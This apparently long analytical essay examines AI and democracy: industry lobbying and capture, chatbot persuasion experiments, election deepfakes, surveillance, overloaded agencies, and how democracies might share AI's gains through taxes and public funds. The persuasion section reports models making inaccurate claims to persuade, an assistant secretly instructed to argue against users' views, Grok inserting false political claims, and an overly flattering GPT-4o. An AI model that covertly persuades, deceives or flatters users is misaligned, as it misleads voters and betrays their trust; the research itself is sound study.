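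Gilens and Page replied that people who get what they want only because richer people want it too have no power of their own. This matters if AI moves income from wages to capital, because middle-income and affluent people would then have more to disagree about. But the critics have the better argument about the past, at least against the strong claim that average citizens have no influence. The data also can't measure the influence of someone like Marc Andreessen, whose income is far above the 90th percentile.

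The study also found that even when 80% of the public favoured a change, it happened within four years only 43% of the time. At that rate, a federal AI law with Gallup's level of support would have slightly less than an even chance. A company that wants no law needs only a few allies at the right veto points to block one, even if it hasn't won over the public or helped elect a majority.

### Influence that leaves fewer traces

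Companies find those allies by lobbying. Wei and colleagues cite a finding that 85% of the Washington lobbyists working on AI in 2023 had industry clients or employers. They also note that many companies support regulation more warmly in public than in private. For example, OpenAI told European officials in 2022 that its general-purpose systems should not count as high-risk in themselves. The public learned of this only because *Time* magazine obtained the documents. The version of the AI Act that Parliament approved the next year did not classify those systems as high-risk in themselves. OpenAI may have been right, and other companies were asking for the same thing, so even with the documents it is hard to say how much difference its lobbying made.

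Influence through jobs is even harder to trace. Wei and colleagues cite Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs who joined the AI company Mistral and lobbied for an exemption in the AI Act that would have helped the company. In November 2026 Fortune reported that OpenAI had hired the former Army secretary, Dan Driscoll, two months after he left the Pentagon. Neither case proves that anyone made a decision in office with a future employer in mind. Governments also need people who know the industry, and Britain's AI Security Institute hires from companies whose models it tests.

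Of the three channels, only control of technical information has good public data. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,664 comments about AI that companies, universities, campaigners and others sent to American agencies. University comments cited about eight times as much research as company comments of the same length, which is not what we would expect if companies were overwhelming officials with technical evidence. Trade associations, which usually speak for companies, cited legal sources more than three times as often as the companies did.

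The researchers conclude that there is little sign of capture through public comments alone. That seems right, but companies have the least need to use their advantage there. They can make their case in private meetings, and some of their best evidence, like the material Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment, never becomes public.

Birhane and colleagues looked for capture more broadly and found 249 instances in 100 news articles, most often in how companies frame public debate and in how they evade or reinterpret existing law. They note that they did not try to measure how much capture occurs. Their count also depends on what journalists choose to report, so it would miss a senator's quiet decision not to introduce a bill.

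### What an election can change

The crypto industry's experience shows how campaign money might affect a law without deciding many elections. Fairshake spent heavily in 2024 and took credit for Senator Sherrod Brown's defeat in Ohio. The next year Congress passed the GENIUS Act, which gave the industry rules it wanted for digital tokens tied to the dollar. President Trump's enthusiasm for crypto must have helped, but White argues that much of Fairshake's leverage came from legislators' fear of being its next target. In 2026 Brown won a Senate seat again despite the $64 million, so that fear should now be weaker. Leading the Future has $20 million left, enough to spend what it spent against Bores in only two more races, though nobody in Congress knows in advance which two it would choose.

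The AI industry has no equivalent of the GENIUS Act yet. Congress refused twice in 2025 to block state AI laws, the second time after Leading the Future had launched. Ted Cruz will probably lose the chair of the Commerce Committee in January, which would remove one obstacle to a federal safety law. That has more to do with the national swing to the Democrats than with the AI groups' spending, and the companies will lobby his successor too. People and groups linked to the AI industry gave about $109,000 to Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker, and $104,000 to Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader, according to Tech Influence Watch's *Elections*. Both held safe seats, so the donors were probably seeking goodwill rather than trying to sway the races. If the new Congress cancels state laws and puts little in their place, despite polls showing that most voters want otherwise, the case that the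 industry has captured AI policy will be much stronger.

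## Is AI already weakening democracy?

AI companies' money influences politics much as other industries' money does, but their products could influence it in new ways. Chatbots might change voters' minds, and fakes might deceive them. Surveillance might make protest harder, and masses of machine-written letters or unexplained automated decisions might stop public bodies from working properly. There is good evidence that AI can do most of these things on some scale, but much weaker evidence that it has already made any country less democratic.

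### Persuasion

Persuasion has the strongest experimental evidence. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) studied 76,977 adults in Britain. Most of them chatted for about nine minutes with one of 19 models, which tried to change their mind on one of 707 political issues. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o shifted people's agreement with a political statement by nearly 12 points on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with people who had no such conversation. In a follow-up with people who had talked to GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the initial effect remained after a month.

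Models persuaded best when they packed their messages with factual claims, but this made them less accurate. Raters judged 62% of claims by that version of GPT-4o accurate when it was told to rely on information, compared with 78% under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people by 16 points on average, and that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate. The falsehoods were probably a by-product of making more claims, because telling a model to make things up did not make it more persuasive.

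Tailoring arguments to the individual, which many people fear most, added less than one point. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found no clear gain from tailoring, and none from conversation. But the much larger British study found conversation 41% to 52% more persuasive than a written message.

*Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (2025), by Hause Lin and colleagues, reports similar experiments during real campaigns. The 2,306 Americans in the study knew that the chatbot would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025). Two months before the 2024 election, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and one arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. *AI chatbots can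 effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports these figures and larger shifts, of about 10 points, among opposition voters in samples of 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles.

The biggest shift in opinion came when 500 people discussed a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelic drugs with chatbots, according to Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion*. That makes sense, since few people have spent years forming a view on psychedelics the way they have on Trump. In *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, Vargiu and Nai (2025) note that about a third of the effect on candidate preference lasted a month. They also note that chatbots made more inaccurate claims when arguing for right-leaning candidates, despite instructions to stick to facts.

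*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested AI against 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who were offered prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters chose the issues and prepared for about eight hours, but AI still moved opinion 4.6 points further than they did. Its advantage disappeared when the researchers made it write as slowly and briefly as a person, so it seems to have won mainly by supplying more information.

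Chatbots can also get people to act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could get people to sign real petitions. In the second experiment, a conversation with a model raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. The effect was concentrated among people who already sympathised with the cause, and the methods that changed the most minds did not produce the most signatures. A campaign might therefore gain more by using AI to mobilise its supporters than to convert its opponents, though the results may not extend to voting, which takes more effort than signing a petition.

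### Why this may not move an election

In all these experiments, researchers paid people to take part in a political conversation. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) paid 3,160 American voters to regularly use a general-purpose assistant for whatever they liked. For eight weeks, some participants had a version with secret instructions to argue against the participant's view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Others had an ordinary assistant, and some of those had a single, openly persuasive conversation at the end.

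The open conversation shifted people's views by about half a point on a five-point scale, while eight weeks of secret persuasion shifted them by a tenth of that. If the question had been on a ballot, the open conversation would have changed the vote by 21 percentage points and the secret campaign by 1, which is too small to distinguish from chance. Four in ten people in the secret group never encountered the argument. Participants also rated the assistant as more biased than the ordinary one and were less willing to keep using it.

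An argument's effect on an election depends on how many voters it reaches, how much it sways them and how much of that change lasts until they vote. The table multiplies these factors for three invented cases. Each person who switches sides changes the margin by two votes.

| | Voters reached | Shift among them | Share that lasts | Change in margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voters who happen to ask a biased chatbot about the election | 1% | 10 points | 40% | 0.08 points |
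| A campaign that persuades people to talk to its chatbot | 5% | 10 points | 40% | 0.4 points |
| A secretly biased assistant that half of voters use | 50% | 1 point | All | 1 point |

Trump won Wisconsin by about 0.9 points in 2024, so the last case could have changed the result there. A tiny effect on half the electorate can matter more than a large effect on a few people, so the field experiment is less reassuring than it looks. But one point is probably too high for a presidential race, since Velez and colleagues chose basic income because few Americans hold firm views on it. The company would also have to keep the bias secret, and outsiders could detect it by regularly asking the chatbot the same questions.

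Political conversations with chatbots are rare, but many voters may still have one. In the last week of September 2026, about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting, according to Anthropic figures that Velez and colleagues cite. If those conversations were spread evenly across users, someone who had 20 conversations that week would have had about a 10% chance of discussing elections or voting at least once. Researchers at Britain's AI Security Institute estimated that 13% of the country's eligible voters used a chatbot to help them choose in the 2024 general election.

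AI can clearly persuade people who engage with it. But nobody has shown that it has changed the result of an election.

### Deception

Countries with about half the world's people held national elections in 2024, and many observers expected convincing fakes to disrupt them. In the best-known case, automated phone calls in January imitated President Biden's voice and told New Hampshire Democrats to "save" their votes for November instead of voting in the primary. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* reports that the calls reached an estimated 25,000 voters. Biden won the primary easily, even though supporters had to write in his name. Regulators fined the consultant behind the calls $6 million, but a jury acquitted him of criminal charges in 2025.

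The expected flood of AI fakes did not arrive in 2024. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for AI research, found only 27 that spread widely during that year's British, French and European Parliament elections, and no sign that they had affected the results. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers identified around major elections that year. Meta had an interest in reporting a low figure, but independent research also suggested that AI played a limited role. When Kapoor and Narayanan examined 78 election deepfakes, they found that half were not meant to deceive anyone, and that people could have made similar versions of the deceptive ones cheaply without AI.

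A well-timed fake also failed in Ireland in October 2025. Days before the presidential election, a video imitating a television news bulletin showed the left-wing candidate, Catherine Connolly, withdrawing from the race. She won with 63% of the vote.

Romania is the most serious case of suspected manipulation. Its constitutional court annulled the first round of the presidential election in December 2024, and the ruling mentioned the undisclosed use of AI. But the intelligence reports the government released mostly described coordinated TikTok accounts and paid influencers. Neither needs much AI, so the case is better evidence about online manipulation in general than about AI.

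Fakes may also make it easier to deny real events. In August 2024, Trump claimed that a photograph of a large crowd greeting Harris at an airport was AI-generated, although other pictures and many witnesses confirmed that the crowd was there. In experiments with more than 15,000 Americans, Kaylyn Jackson Schiff and colleagues found that politicians could regain some support by falsely calling a true story misinformation. This worked for written reports of a scandal but not for video. The result for video might be different now that convincing fakes are easy to make.

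Chatbots can spread falsehoods too. In May 2025 xAI's Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments, so clumsily that users noticed immediately. By 2026 concern was growing about a subtler method, in which political groups publish material for chatbots to find and repeat. A chatbot's false answer is harder for others to challenge than a false video that spreads publicly, because usually only the user sees it.

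The evidence suggests that AI fakes had little effect on election results in 2024 and 2025. It is less informative about the tools available at the end of 2026. Counts of known fakes also miss any that spread in private messages or were good enough to go undetected. AI deception has done clearer damage outside elections, through fraud and fake sexual images.

### Surveillance

The best non-experimental evidence is on surveillance, but it comes from an autocracy. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) studied facial recognition in China by combining data on 9,267 protests, demands and threats reported in the news between 2014 and 2020 with records of what local police and other public bodies bought from AI companies.

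One study found that the police bought more facial recognition after unrest. A rise in unrest of one standard deviation (a measure of how much something varies) was followed by a rise in purchases of about 0.2 standard deviations the next quarter. Purchases had risen only slightly beforehand, which suggests officials were reacting to the unrest.

It was harder to find out whether the technology worked. Places that expect unrest buy more surveillance technology, so a simple comparison could make surveillance look like a cause of protest. Beraja and colleagues solved this problem by using weather conditions such as rain and thunder, which affect whether people protest on a given day but which the police can't control. They found that weather that usually favoured unrest had a smaller effect in places whose police had already bought more facial recognition. AI bought by bodies such as hospitals,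 banks and schools made no such difference, so the result isn't simply a sign that richer or more technically advanced cities are calmer.

The police also hired fewer staff after buying the technology, and desk jobs made up a larger share of their positions. This supports the worry that AI could make a government less dependent on people who might refuse an order. The contracts also helped the industry. Two years after a company's first contract with police in a place with recent unrest, it was producing about 49% more software, including products for ordinary businesses.

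The study has limits. Police often bought better cameras at the same time, so facial recognition may explain only part of the effect. The unrest data come from news reports, and police who are good at suppressing protest may also be good at keeping it out of the news. The researchers argue, however, that China seldom censors coverage of local unrest. They don't claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability.

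In later work, the same four economists found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely to import Chinese surveillance AI, especially in years of unrest, and that these imports coincided with a decline in the quality of those countries' institutions. The imports may not have caused the decline, since a government that has already decided to weaken the courts might buy surveillance equipment as part of the same plan.

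Most evidence from established democracies comes from individual cases. In March 2025 Axios reported that the US State Department would use AI to review the social media accounts of foreign students and revoke the visas of those who appeared to support Hamas. The government said that visitors who support terrorists should not be in the country. Critics said the programme would frighten students out of lawful protest. A study like the Chinese one could test that claim, but it would need detailed records of which people or places the government was watching.

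### Overload and opacity

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues describe government as a loop in which citizens send in votes, complaints and opinions, institutions turn these into decisions, and citizens respond to the results. They identify seven ways AI could disrupt this loop, even if every model behaves well. The table lists these threats with some of the better evidence for each.

| Threat | How it would weaken democracy | Evidence |
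|---|---|---|
| **Belief homogenisation** | People rely on a few similar models, so public debate contains fewer ideas | Text from models contains less varied ideas than text from people |
| **Belief reinforcement** | Assistants designed to please make users' existing views harder to change | OpenAI withdrew an overly flattering version of GPT-4o in April 2025 |
| **Congested bureaucracy** | Machine-written submissions overwhelm officials | A few documented cases |
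| **Epistemic flood** | Plausible content costs less to make than to check | The New Hampshire calls led to an investigation across several states |
| **Unauditable authority** | Nobody can establish why a system made a decision | The reasons a model gives may not match how it reached its answer |
| **Normative centralisation** | Governments that buy a model also get its developer's values | The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over military uses |
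| **Power concentration** | Governments and companies need citizens less | Mostly comparisons with oil states |

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues argue that all seven threats are already visible to some degree, and that AI worsens existing inequalities of influence more than it creates new ones. Much of their evidence shows that a threat is plausible but doesn't measure harm to any institution. The two threats to belief are also hard to test together. The researchers think people's arguments could become more similar while their underlying views harden and move apart. That is possible, but it means that evidence of either convergence or division could seem to confirm the theory.

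After the 2020 election, activists sent so many requests for public records to Maricopa County in Arizona that staff had to stop other election work to answer them. That case did not involve AI, but others have involved machine-written submissions. In 2019 a Harvard student, Max Weiss, used an early language model to write 1,001 comments on a proposed change to Idaho's Medicaid programme. They made up more than half of the comments the government received, and people who tried to tell them apart from human-written comments did no better than chance. Weiss told officials what he had done and withdrew the comments.

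A campaign in southern California may have influenced a vote on environmental policy. The Los Angeles Times reported in 2026 that an AI-assisted platform had produced more than 20,000 comments opposing a plan to phase out gas appliances. The regional air quality board rejected the plan by 7 votes to 5 in June 2025. When its staff contacted a small number of the supposed senders, at least three said they had not written. Others may have agreed with the comments sent in their names, and board members had other reasons to oppose the plan, so the comments may not have decided the vote.

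One official would need about four months to read 20,000 comments at two minutes each. An agency can use AI to sort them, but the sorting system's errors then determine whom officials hear. Agencies could also require proof of identity or charge for priority. Either would reduce the number of comments, but would also exclude some people who have a real complaint but little time or money.

The clearest harm from opaque decisions predates chatbots. The Dutch tax authority used a risk-scoring algorithm to help select families for checks on their childcare benefits. Officials who reviewed a flagged family received no explanation of its high score. The authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud, and the government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. As with Australia's Robodebt, harsh laws and officials who ignored warnings caused much of the harm. More capable AI could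 make such decisions more accurate, but officials would still need a way to detect its errors.

### Help for voters

The features that make chatbots persuasive can also make them useful to voters. In randomised trials, researchers at the AI Security Institute found that people who asked a chatbot about political issues learned roughly as much as people who searched the internet. Thomas Costello and colleagues (2024) had people talk to GPT-4 about a conspiracy theory they believed, and their belief in it fell by about 20% on average, an effect that lasted at least two months. But a model with different instructions can also promote a conspiracy theory.

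AI can improve political arguments without being used to persuade anyone. *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse* (Argyle, Bail and colleagues, 2023) tested an assistant that suggested rewordings during heated online political conversations. When one person had the assistant, the other rated the conversation more highly, and both became more willing to let political opponents express and advocate their views. Neither changed position on the policy they were discussing. None of these studies shows that voters made better choices, so the evidence for benefits has much the same weakness as the evidence for harm.

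### What caused the decline

Generative AI can't have started the decline of democracy, because ChatGPT appeared only in November 2022. By then the share of the world's people living in liberal democracies had been shrinking for years, and the governments of Hungary and Turkey had weakened the courts and the press.

Older kinds of AI fit the timing of the decline better, because social media companies were using machine learning to choose what people saw during much of it. In 2020, researchers working with Meta switched some Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds and found no measurable effect on political polarisation after three months. In a 2024 experiment, another team moved hostile partisan posts lower in people's feeds on X. After ten days, users' feelings towards the other party had warmed by about 2 points on a 100-point scale. These experiments changed the feeds of a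 small number of people, so they can't show what happens when an algorithm influences a whole country's politicians and journalists as well as its voters.

AI is not an obvious cause of the recent decline in American democracy either. V-Dem found the steepest fall in Congress's ability to check the president, which persuasive chatbots and fake videos do little to explain. AI may have made some government actions easier, such as searching visa holders' posts, but officials could have taken most of them without it.

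Comparing countries' democracy scores is unlikely to reveal a small effect of AI. V-Dem's uncertainty range for the American score in 2025 is 0.11 wide on a scale from 0 to 1, so a loss of 0.02 caused by AI would be impossible to detect in one country. Richer countries also tend to adopt AI sooner, and they differ from poorer ones in many other ways. Sudden interruptions in access to AI could provide a fairer comparison, but they are usually too short. Italy, for example, lost access to ChatGPT for only about four weeks in 2023.

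More specific data would help:

- **Persuasion.** AI companies could let outside researchers measure how many voters discuss elections with chatbots, while auditors ask the same political questions every week and look for sudden changes in the answers.
- **Deception.** Researchers could survey voters soon after a fake appears, and compare areas where it spread widely with similar areas where it did not.
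- **Surveillance.** Police forces in democracies could publish what they buy and when they start using it, so that researchers could check whether protests then become smaller or rarer.
- **Overload.** Agencies could contact a random sample of the people whose names appear on submissions, and record how long genuine complaints wait for an answer.

An agency could do some of this cheaply. If it contacted 200 randomly chosen senders and all replied, it could estimate the share of false names to within about 7 percentage points. The southern California board's staff had the right idea but contacted too few people to tell whether the three who hadn't written were rare exceptions.

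## Do democracies share gains more widely than other governments?

Governments that need votes should have more reason than dictators to spread the gains from AI. No country has yet distributed gains from transformative AI, so the evidence comes from how different governments have handled economic growth, famine and disease.

### Growth after a country becomes democratic

In *Democracy Does Cause Growth*, Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues (2019) followed 175 countries from 1960 to 2010, a period with 122 transitions to democracy and 71 reversals. They estimate that becoming a democracy makes a country's GDP per head about 20% higher after 25 years than it would have been otherwise, or roughly 0.7% of extra growth a year.

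The main difficulty is that dictatorships tend to fall during slumps. A new democracy therefore starts out poor, and a careless comparison would blame its new government for the old one's recession. Acemoglu and his co-authors dealt with this in three ways:

1. They compared each country with its own past, allowing for the path of its GDP in the years before the change.
2. They used recent GDP to estimate how likely each country was to democratise, and gave more weight to the dictatorships that most resembled the new democracies.
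3. They used regional waves of democratisation, like the one in Eastern Europe after 1989. A wave makes a country more likely to democratise for reasons that have little to do with its own economic prospects.

The first method gives an effect of about 20%, the second 20% to 25%, and the third about 25%. The third estimate would be misleading if a regional wave also brought new trade or investment. The researchers tried to account for this.

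Acemoglu told MIT News that new democracies are not appreciably richer after five or six years, and only a little richer after 10 to 15. The evidence on why they become richer is less clear-cut, but democracies seem to invest more and to provide more schooling and health care. The benefits of these come slowly, which is a problem if AI transforms an economy within a decade.

The study also uses a low threshold for democracy. It counts Bangladesh and Kyrgyzstan as democracies in 2010, so it mostly measures what happens when a dictatorship starts holding real elections. It provides little evidence about what the United States would lose if its courts and Congress grew weaker while elections continued.

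### More tax, but not clearly less inequality

Growth can still go mainly to the rich. The standard theory of why democracy should prevent this comes from the economists Allan Meltzer and Scott Richard (1981). If five people earn $10,000, $20,000, $30,000, $60,000 and $130,000, their average income is $50,000, so a 20% tax shared out equally would give each of them $10,000. If only the richest three can vote, the middle voter earns $60,000 and opposes the tax, which would take $12,000. If all five can vote, the middle voter earns $30,000 and supports the tax, which would take $6,000.

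If AI raised the top income to $630,000 and left the others unchanged, the same tax would give everyone $30,000, and the middle voter would still pay only $6,000. On this theory, democracies should share AI's gains very widely.

*Democracy, Redistribution and Inequality* (Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues, 2013) found that democracy raises tax revenue as a share of GDP by about 16%, which would take a country from 20% of GDP to about 23%, but found no robust fall in inequality. Poor data on inequality may hide some of the effect. The paper also suggests several reasons why democracy might not reduce inequality.

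Rich people who lose their monopoly on voting can put more effort into other kinds of power, such as lobbying or control of the local police. In line with this, inequality tended to rise after democratisation where a few families owned most of the land. The middle class may also vote for benefits that go mainly to itself. Democracy can also raise inequality by opening up careers that a dictatorship had closed, which few people would count as a failure. Inequality rose in South Africa after apartheid, probably in part because some black South Africans could take well-paid jobs while others remained poor.

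The first two reasons apply to AI fairly directly. A democracy would probably collect more of the money than a dictatorship that relied on taxes just as much, but well-organised groups could still decide who receives it.

### Famine and who notices it

Democracies have a better record of preventing the worst outcomes, such as famine. The economist Amartya Sen argued in *Democracy as a Universal Value* (1999) that no substantial famine had ever struck an independent democracy with a relatively free press. He reasoned that governments can easily prevent famine if they try, and that elections and newspapers pressure them into making the effort.

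India is his main example. About three million people died in the Bengal famine of 1943, under British rule, and India has had no comparable famine since independence. In China, tens of millions died of famine under Communist Party rule between 1958 and 1962, while local officials exaggerated the harvest and no newspaper could contradict them. The same party later presided over one of the largest reductions in poverty in history, so one-party rule can produce very good results as well as terrible ones.

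Critics point to famines that Sen's theory doesn't explain easily. Myhrvold-Hanssen (2003), in *Democracy, News Media, and Famine Prevention*, cites the famine of 1966 and 1967 in the Indian state of Bihar, which had elections and a free press. Plümper and Neumayer (2007), in *Famine Mortality, Rational Political Inactivity, and International Food Aid*, suggest an explanation: a government may have little to gain politically from preventing deaths if the victims are few and have little influence. Malawi had a famine in 2002 even though it had a free press and its government paid close attention to food supplies. Rubin (2008), in *The Malawi 2002 Famine*, blames the weak state's deteriorating relations with the foreign donors it depended on.

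In *Famine in the Dark* (World Peace Foundation, 2025), Alex de Waal compared a historical list of famines with V-Dem's scores for freedom of expression. He found that most famines, especially the large ones, occurred where censorship was heavy. In most of the exceptions, the government could do little or was willing to neglect the minority affected. Censorship often accompanies war and poverty, which may explain part of the pattern, but the pattern fits Sen's argument well.

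If AI suddenly put millions of people out of work, the harm would be as visible as a famine, and elected governments would be under heavy pressure to respond. Slow harm to a small group, such as translators or the residents of one town, would be less visible and put less pressure on governments, as in Bihar.

### Trust and COVID-19

Governments of every kind faced the COVID-19 pandemic at nearly the same time. In *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues (2022) estimated infections and deaths in 177 countries up to September 2021. They adjusted for things governments can't quickly change, such as income and the age of the population, and looked for links between the adjusted results and 28 measures of health systems, politics and society.

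Countries with more trust and less corruption tended to have fewer COVID-19 infections. If the links are causal, raising trust between people to at least Denmark's level everywhere might have cut infections worldwide by 40%, and doing the same for trust in government might have cut them by 13%. Among richer countries, those with more trust also vaccinated more people. How likely infected people were to die had no clear link with an index of electoral democracy or with official scores of pandemic preparedness, on which the United States had ranked first in 2019.

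Trust is hard to compare across political systems, because people in a dictatorship may hesitate to tell a pollster that they distrust the government. The infection figures are estimates from a model. The study also ended before China changed its policy, when the country still had one of the lowest infection rates in the world. The government could impose lockdowns quickly, but it was slow to find out that they had stopped working. It kept them until December 2022, then dropped them within weeks of rare street protests, before enough old people had been fully vaccinated. Most outside estimates of the deaths that followed exceed a million.

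China adopted its rules for generative AI just as quickly. Regulators published a draft in April 2023, and the rules took effect four months later. The EU's AI Act took 39 months, though it covers far more. Under China's rules, companies that offer chatbots to the public must register their algorithms and pass a security assessment, and the output must reflect "core socialist values".

Chinese companies and scholars did influence the final rules. The draft would have required companies to guarantee that their training data were accurate, while the final version only requires them to take effective steps to improve the data. But Chinese citizens can't ask a court to strike down a ministry's rules, vote out the people who wrote them or run a newspaper campaign against them. Workers who think AI's profits are going to the wrong people therefore depend on officials already sharing that view.

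### A worker, a machine and the tax code

Democracies can also misdirect gains with little public notice. In *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?*, Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020) calculated how heavily the United States taxes labour and capital. The tax rate on labour was between 25.5% and 33.5% of what employers pay. The rate on returns from software and equipment was about 20% in 2000, 10% in the 2010s and 5% after the 2017 tax cuts. About half of the fall before 2017 came from rules that let companies deduct the cost of new equipment sooner.

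Suppose a firm can fill a job with either a worker who wants to take home $60,000 a year or a $300,000 machine. The machine loses 14% of its value ($42,000) each year, and its investors want an annual after-tax return of 10% ($30,000). In the table, the worker's pay is taxed at 25% and the machine's return at 5%.

| | Worker | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost without tax | $60,000 | $72,000 |
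| Tax | $20,000 | about $1,600 |
| Cost to the firm | $80,000 | about $73,600 |

The firm buys the machine and saves about $6,400 a year, but the government loses about $18,400 in tax. The country is $12,000 worse off because it uses $72,000 of machinery to do a job that a worker would have done for $60,000. If the tax on the machine's return were also 25%, the machine would cost the firm $82,000 and the firm would keep the worker.

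Acemoglu and his co-authors call automation "so-so" when it replaces people but barely improves productivity. The Tax Foundation's *Increasing the Tax Burden on Automation Hurts Workers* uses the example of a self-checkout till, and objects that the argument ignores what else the cashiers could be doing. A machine that did the job for $20,000 would be worth buying under either tax.

Michel (2026), in *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, disputes the premise. Companies already deduct wages in the year they pay them, so he thinks deducting machines immediately is equal treatment. He also argues that workers mostly bear payroll taxes through lower pay. In the example, a worker who accepted $45,000 after tax would cost the firm only $60,000 and would keep the job. The tax would then not change the firm's decision, but it would still reduce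 the worker's pay.

Economists who commented on the 2020 paper had other doubts. Eric Zwick thought it underestimated how much investment would fall if taxes on capital rose. Lawrence Katz doubted that officials could tell software that replaces workers from software that helps them. He also cited French research in which automation increased employment in industries that face foreign competition.

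Congress has since moved further in the direction that Acemoglu and his co-authors criticised. A 2025 law permanently allows companies to deduct the full cost of most equipment in the first year, if they bought it after January 19, 2025 (IRS, 2026). The Congressional Research Service's *CRS Model Estimates of Marginal Effective Tax Rates on Investment* (2025) estimates the tax on corporate investment at 3.3% for equipment and 1.8% for software. If a company borrows all the money for the software, the rate is minus 23.3%, in effect a subsidy. These figures come from a different model than the earlier 5% figure, so the small drop means little, but the gap between taxes on labour and taxes on machines has clearly not closed.

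The effect on what companies buy may be modest. The Congressional Research Service's *Marginal Effective Tax Rates* estimates that the 2025 write-offs reduced the cost of using capital by 2.3%, enough to increase investment by about 1.4%. Brookings' *Do existing tax rules weaken OBBBA's pro-investment incentives?* adds that other tax rules may stop large corporations from benefiting fully. AI that does a job for a tenth of the cost will replace people under any tax code, so fixing this bias would mainly save jobs where the choice between AI and a worker is close.

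### Taxing the use of AI

If AI does replace a lot of paid work, governments will need other ways to collect and share money. One proposal is a tax on tokens, the small pieces of text that language models read and write and that AI companies often use to set prices. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes adding a percentage to the price. With a 10% tax, a company that billed a customer $1 would owe 10 cents to the government of the country where the customer lives.

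The government would need to know how many tokens a company really sold. Irwin and his co-authors want the cloud companies that run the models to check, in three stages:

1. The cloud company compares the AI company's reported tokens with its own records.
2. If that fails, it charges a standard amount, based on average use of that kind of model.
3. If that fails too, the AI company must let outside auditors see how the model generated its output.

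For now only the third stage would work, because nobody has solved the technical problems in the first two. Companies would also resist it most, because it exposes their secrets. A firm that ran an open model on its own computers would escape all three stages.

The tax would apply only to final customers, so it would not discourage companies from investing in AI. This avoids one of Michel's objections, that a tax on computing power raises costs at every stage of production and is hidden in the price of everything. But it also exempts an insurer that replaces its claims staff with AI agents. The tax would therefore raise money from people who pay for chatbots but have little effect on whether companies replace workers with AI. Many countries already charge value-added tax on foreign digital services, including AI subscriptions, and could raise that tax instead.

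Irwin and his co-authors prefer taxing tokens to taxing computing power because a more efficient model uses less computing for the same work. A tax set as a percentage of the price has a similar weakness, because the revenue from each token falls whenever the price does.

### Public stakes and direct payments

Governments could also own part of the AI industry. In a 2021 essay, *Moore's Law for Everything*, OpenAI's Sam Altman proposed that large American companies hand over 2.5% of their value each year in shares to a fund that would pay every adult. The US government set a more limited precedent in August 2025, when it took a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel in return for subsidies, most of which Congress had already approved.

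A single stake would not pay people much at today's valuations. The table assumes that the public owns 10% of the AI industry and that the fund pays out 3% a year, divided equally among 340 million Americans.

| Value of the AI companies | Public stake | Yearly payout | Per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.5 trillion (Anthropic alone) | $150 billion | $4.5 billion | $13 |
| $15 trillion | $1.5 trillion | $45 billion | $132 |
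| $150 trillion | $15 trillion | $450 billion | $1,324 |

A payment of $1,000 a month would cost about $4.1 trillion a year, nine times the payout in the bottom row. Public ownership is better understood as insurance, because it pays little if AI turns out to be an ordinary industry and a great deal if AI companies come to own most of the economy.

The government would need to acquire the shares fairly, hire competent managers and keep politicians from spending the capital. Norway's oil fund invests only abroad, and a guideline limits what the government takes out to about 3% of its value a year. A fund that owned American AI companies could not keep its investments separate from domestic regulation, because the same government would decide whether a model was safe to release and would lose money if it blocked the release.

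Direct payments are simpler, but a government has to know who its people are and how to reach them. When Congress approved pandemic payments in 2020, an estimated 12 million eligible Americans risked missing out because they didn't file tax returns. Later politicians can also cut payments. Alaska has paid residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982, but in 2016 the governor cut it by about half to help close a budget gap, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut.

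The usual objection to cash payments is that people would stop working. In the largest recent American trial, published in 2024, 1,000 people on low incomes received $1,000 a month for three years. They worked about 1.3 hours a week less than a comparison group. That reduction would matter today, but much less in an economy that no longer needed most people's labour. A deeper concern, also raised about rentier states, is that people who live on payments have little bargaining power.

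American politicians talked about these ideas in 2026 more than they acted on them. Michel reports that the former presidential candidate Andrew Yang called for a tax on computing power and that the Nobel laureate Simon Johnson supported one. He also cites a June report in the New York Times that President Trump wants AI companies to "give something back to the public". The closest thing to a federal programme is in the 2025 tax law, which puts $1,000 into an investment account for each American child born from 2025 through 2028. The money goes into funds that track the American stock market, so these children will own a very small share of the companies that profit from AI.

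### Countries that use AI but don't build it

Nothing in the research on growth or famine suggests that democracies share gains with foreigners as they do with their own voters. About four in five people live outside the United States and China, the two countries where companies build nearly all the frontier models. These people can't vote for the governments that regulate those companies, including the American government, whose export controls cut them off from two of Anthropic's models in June 2026.

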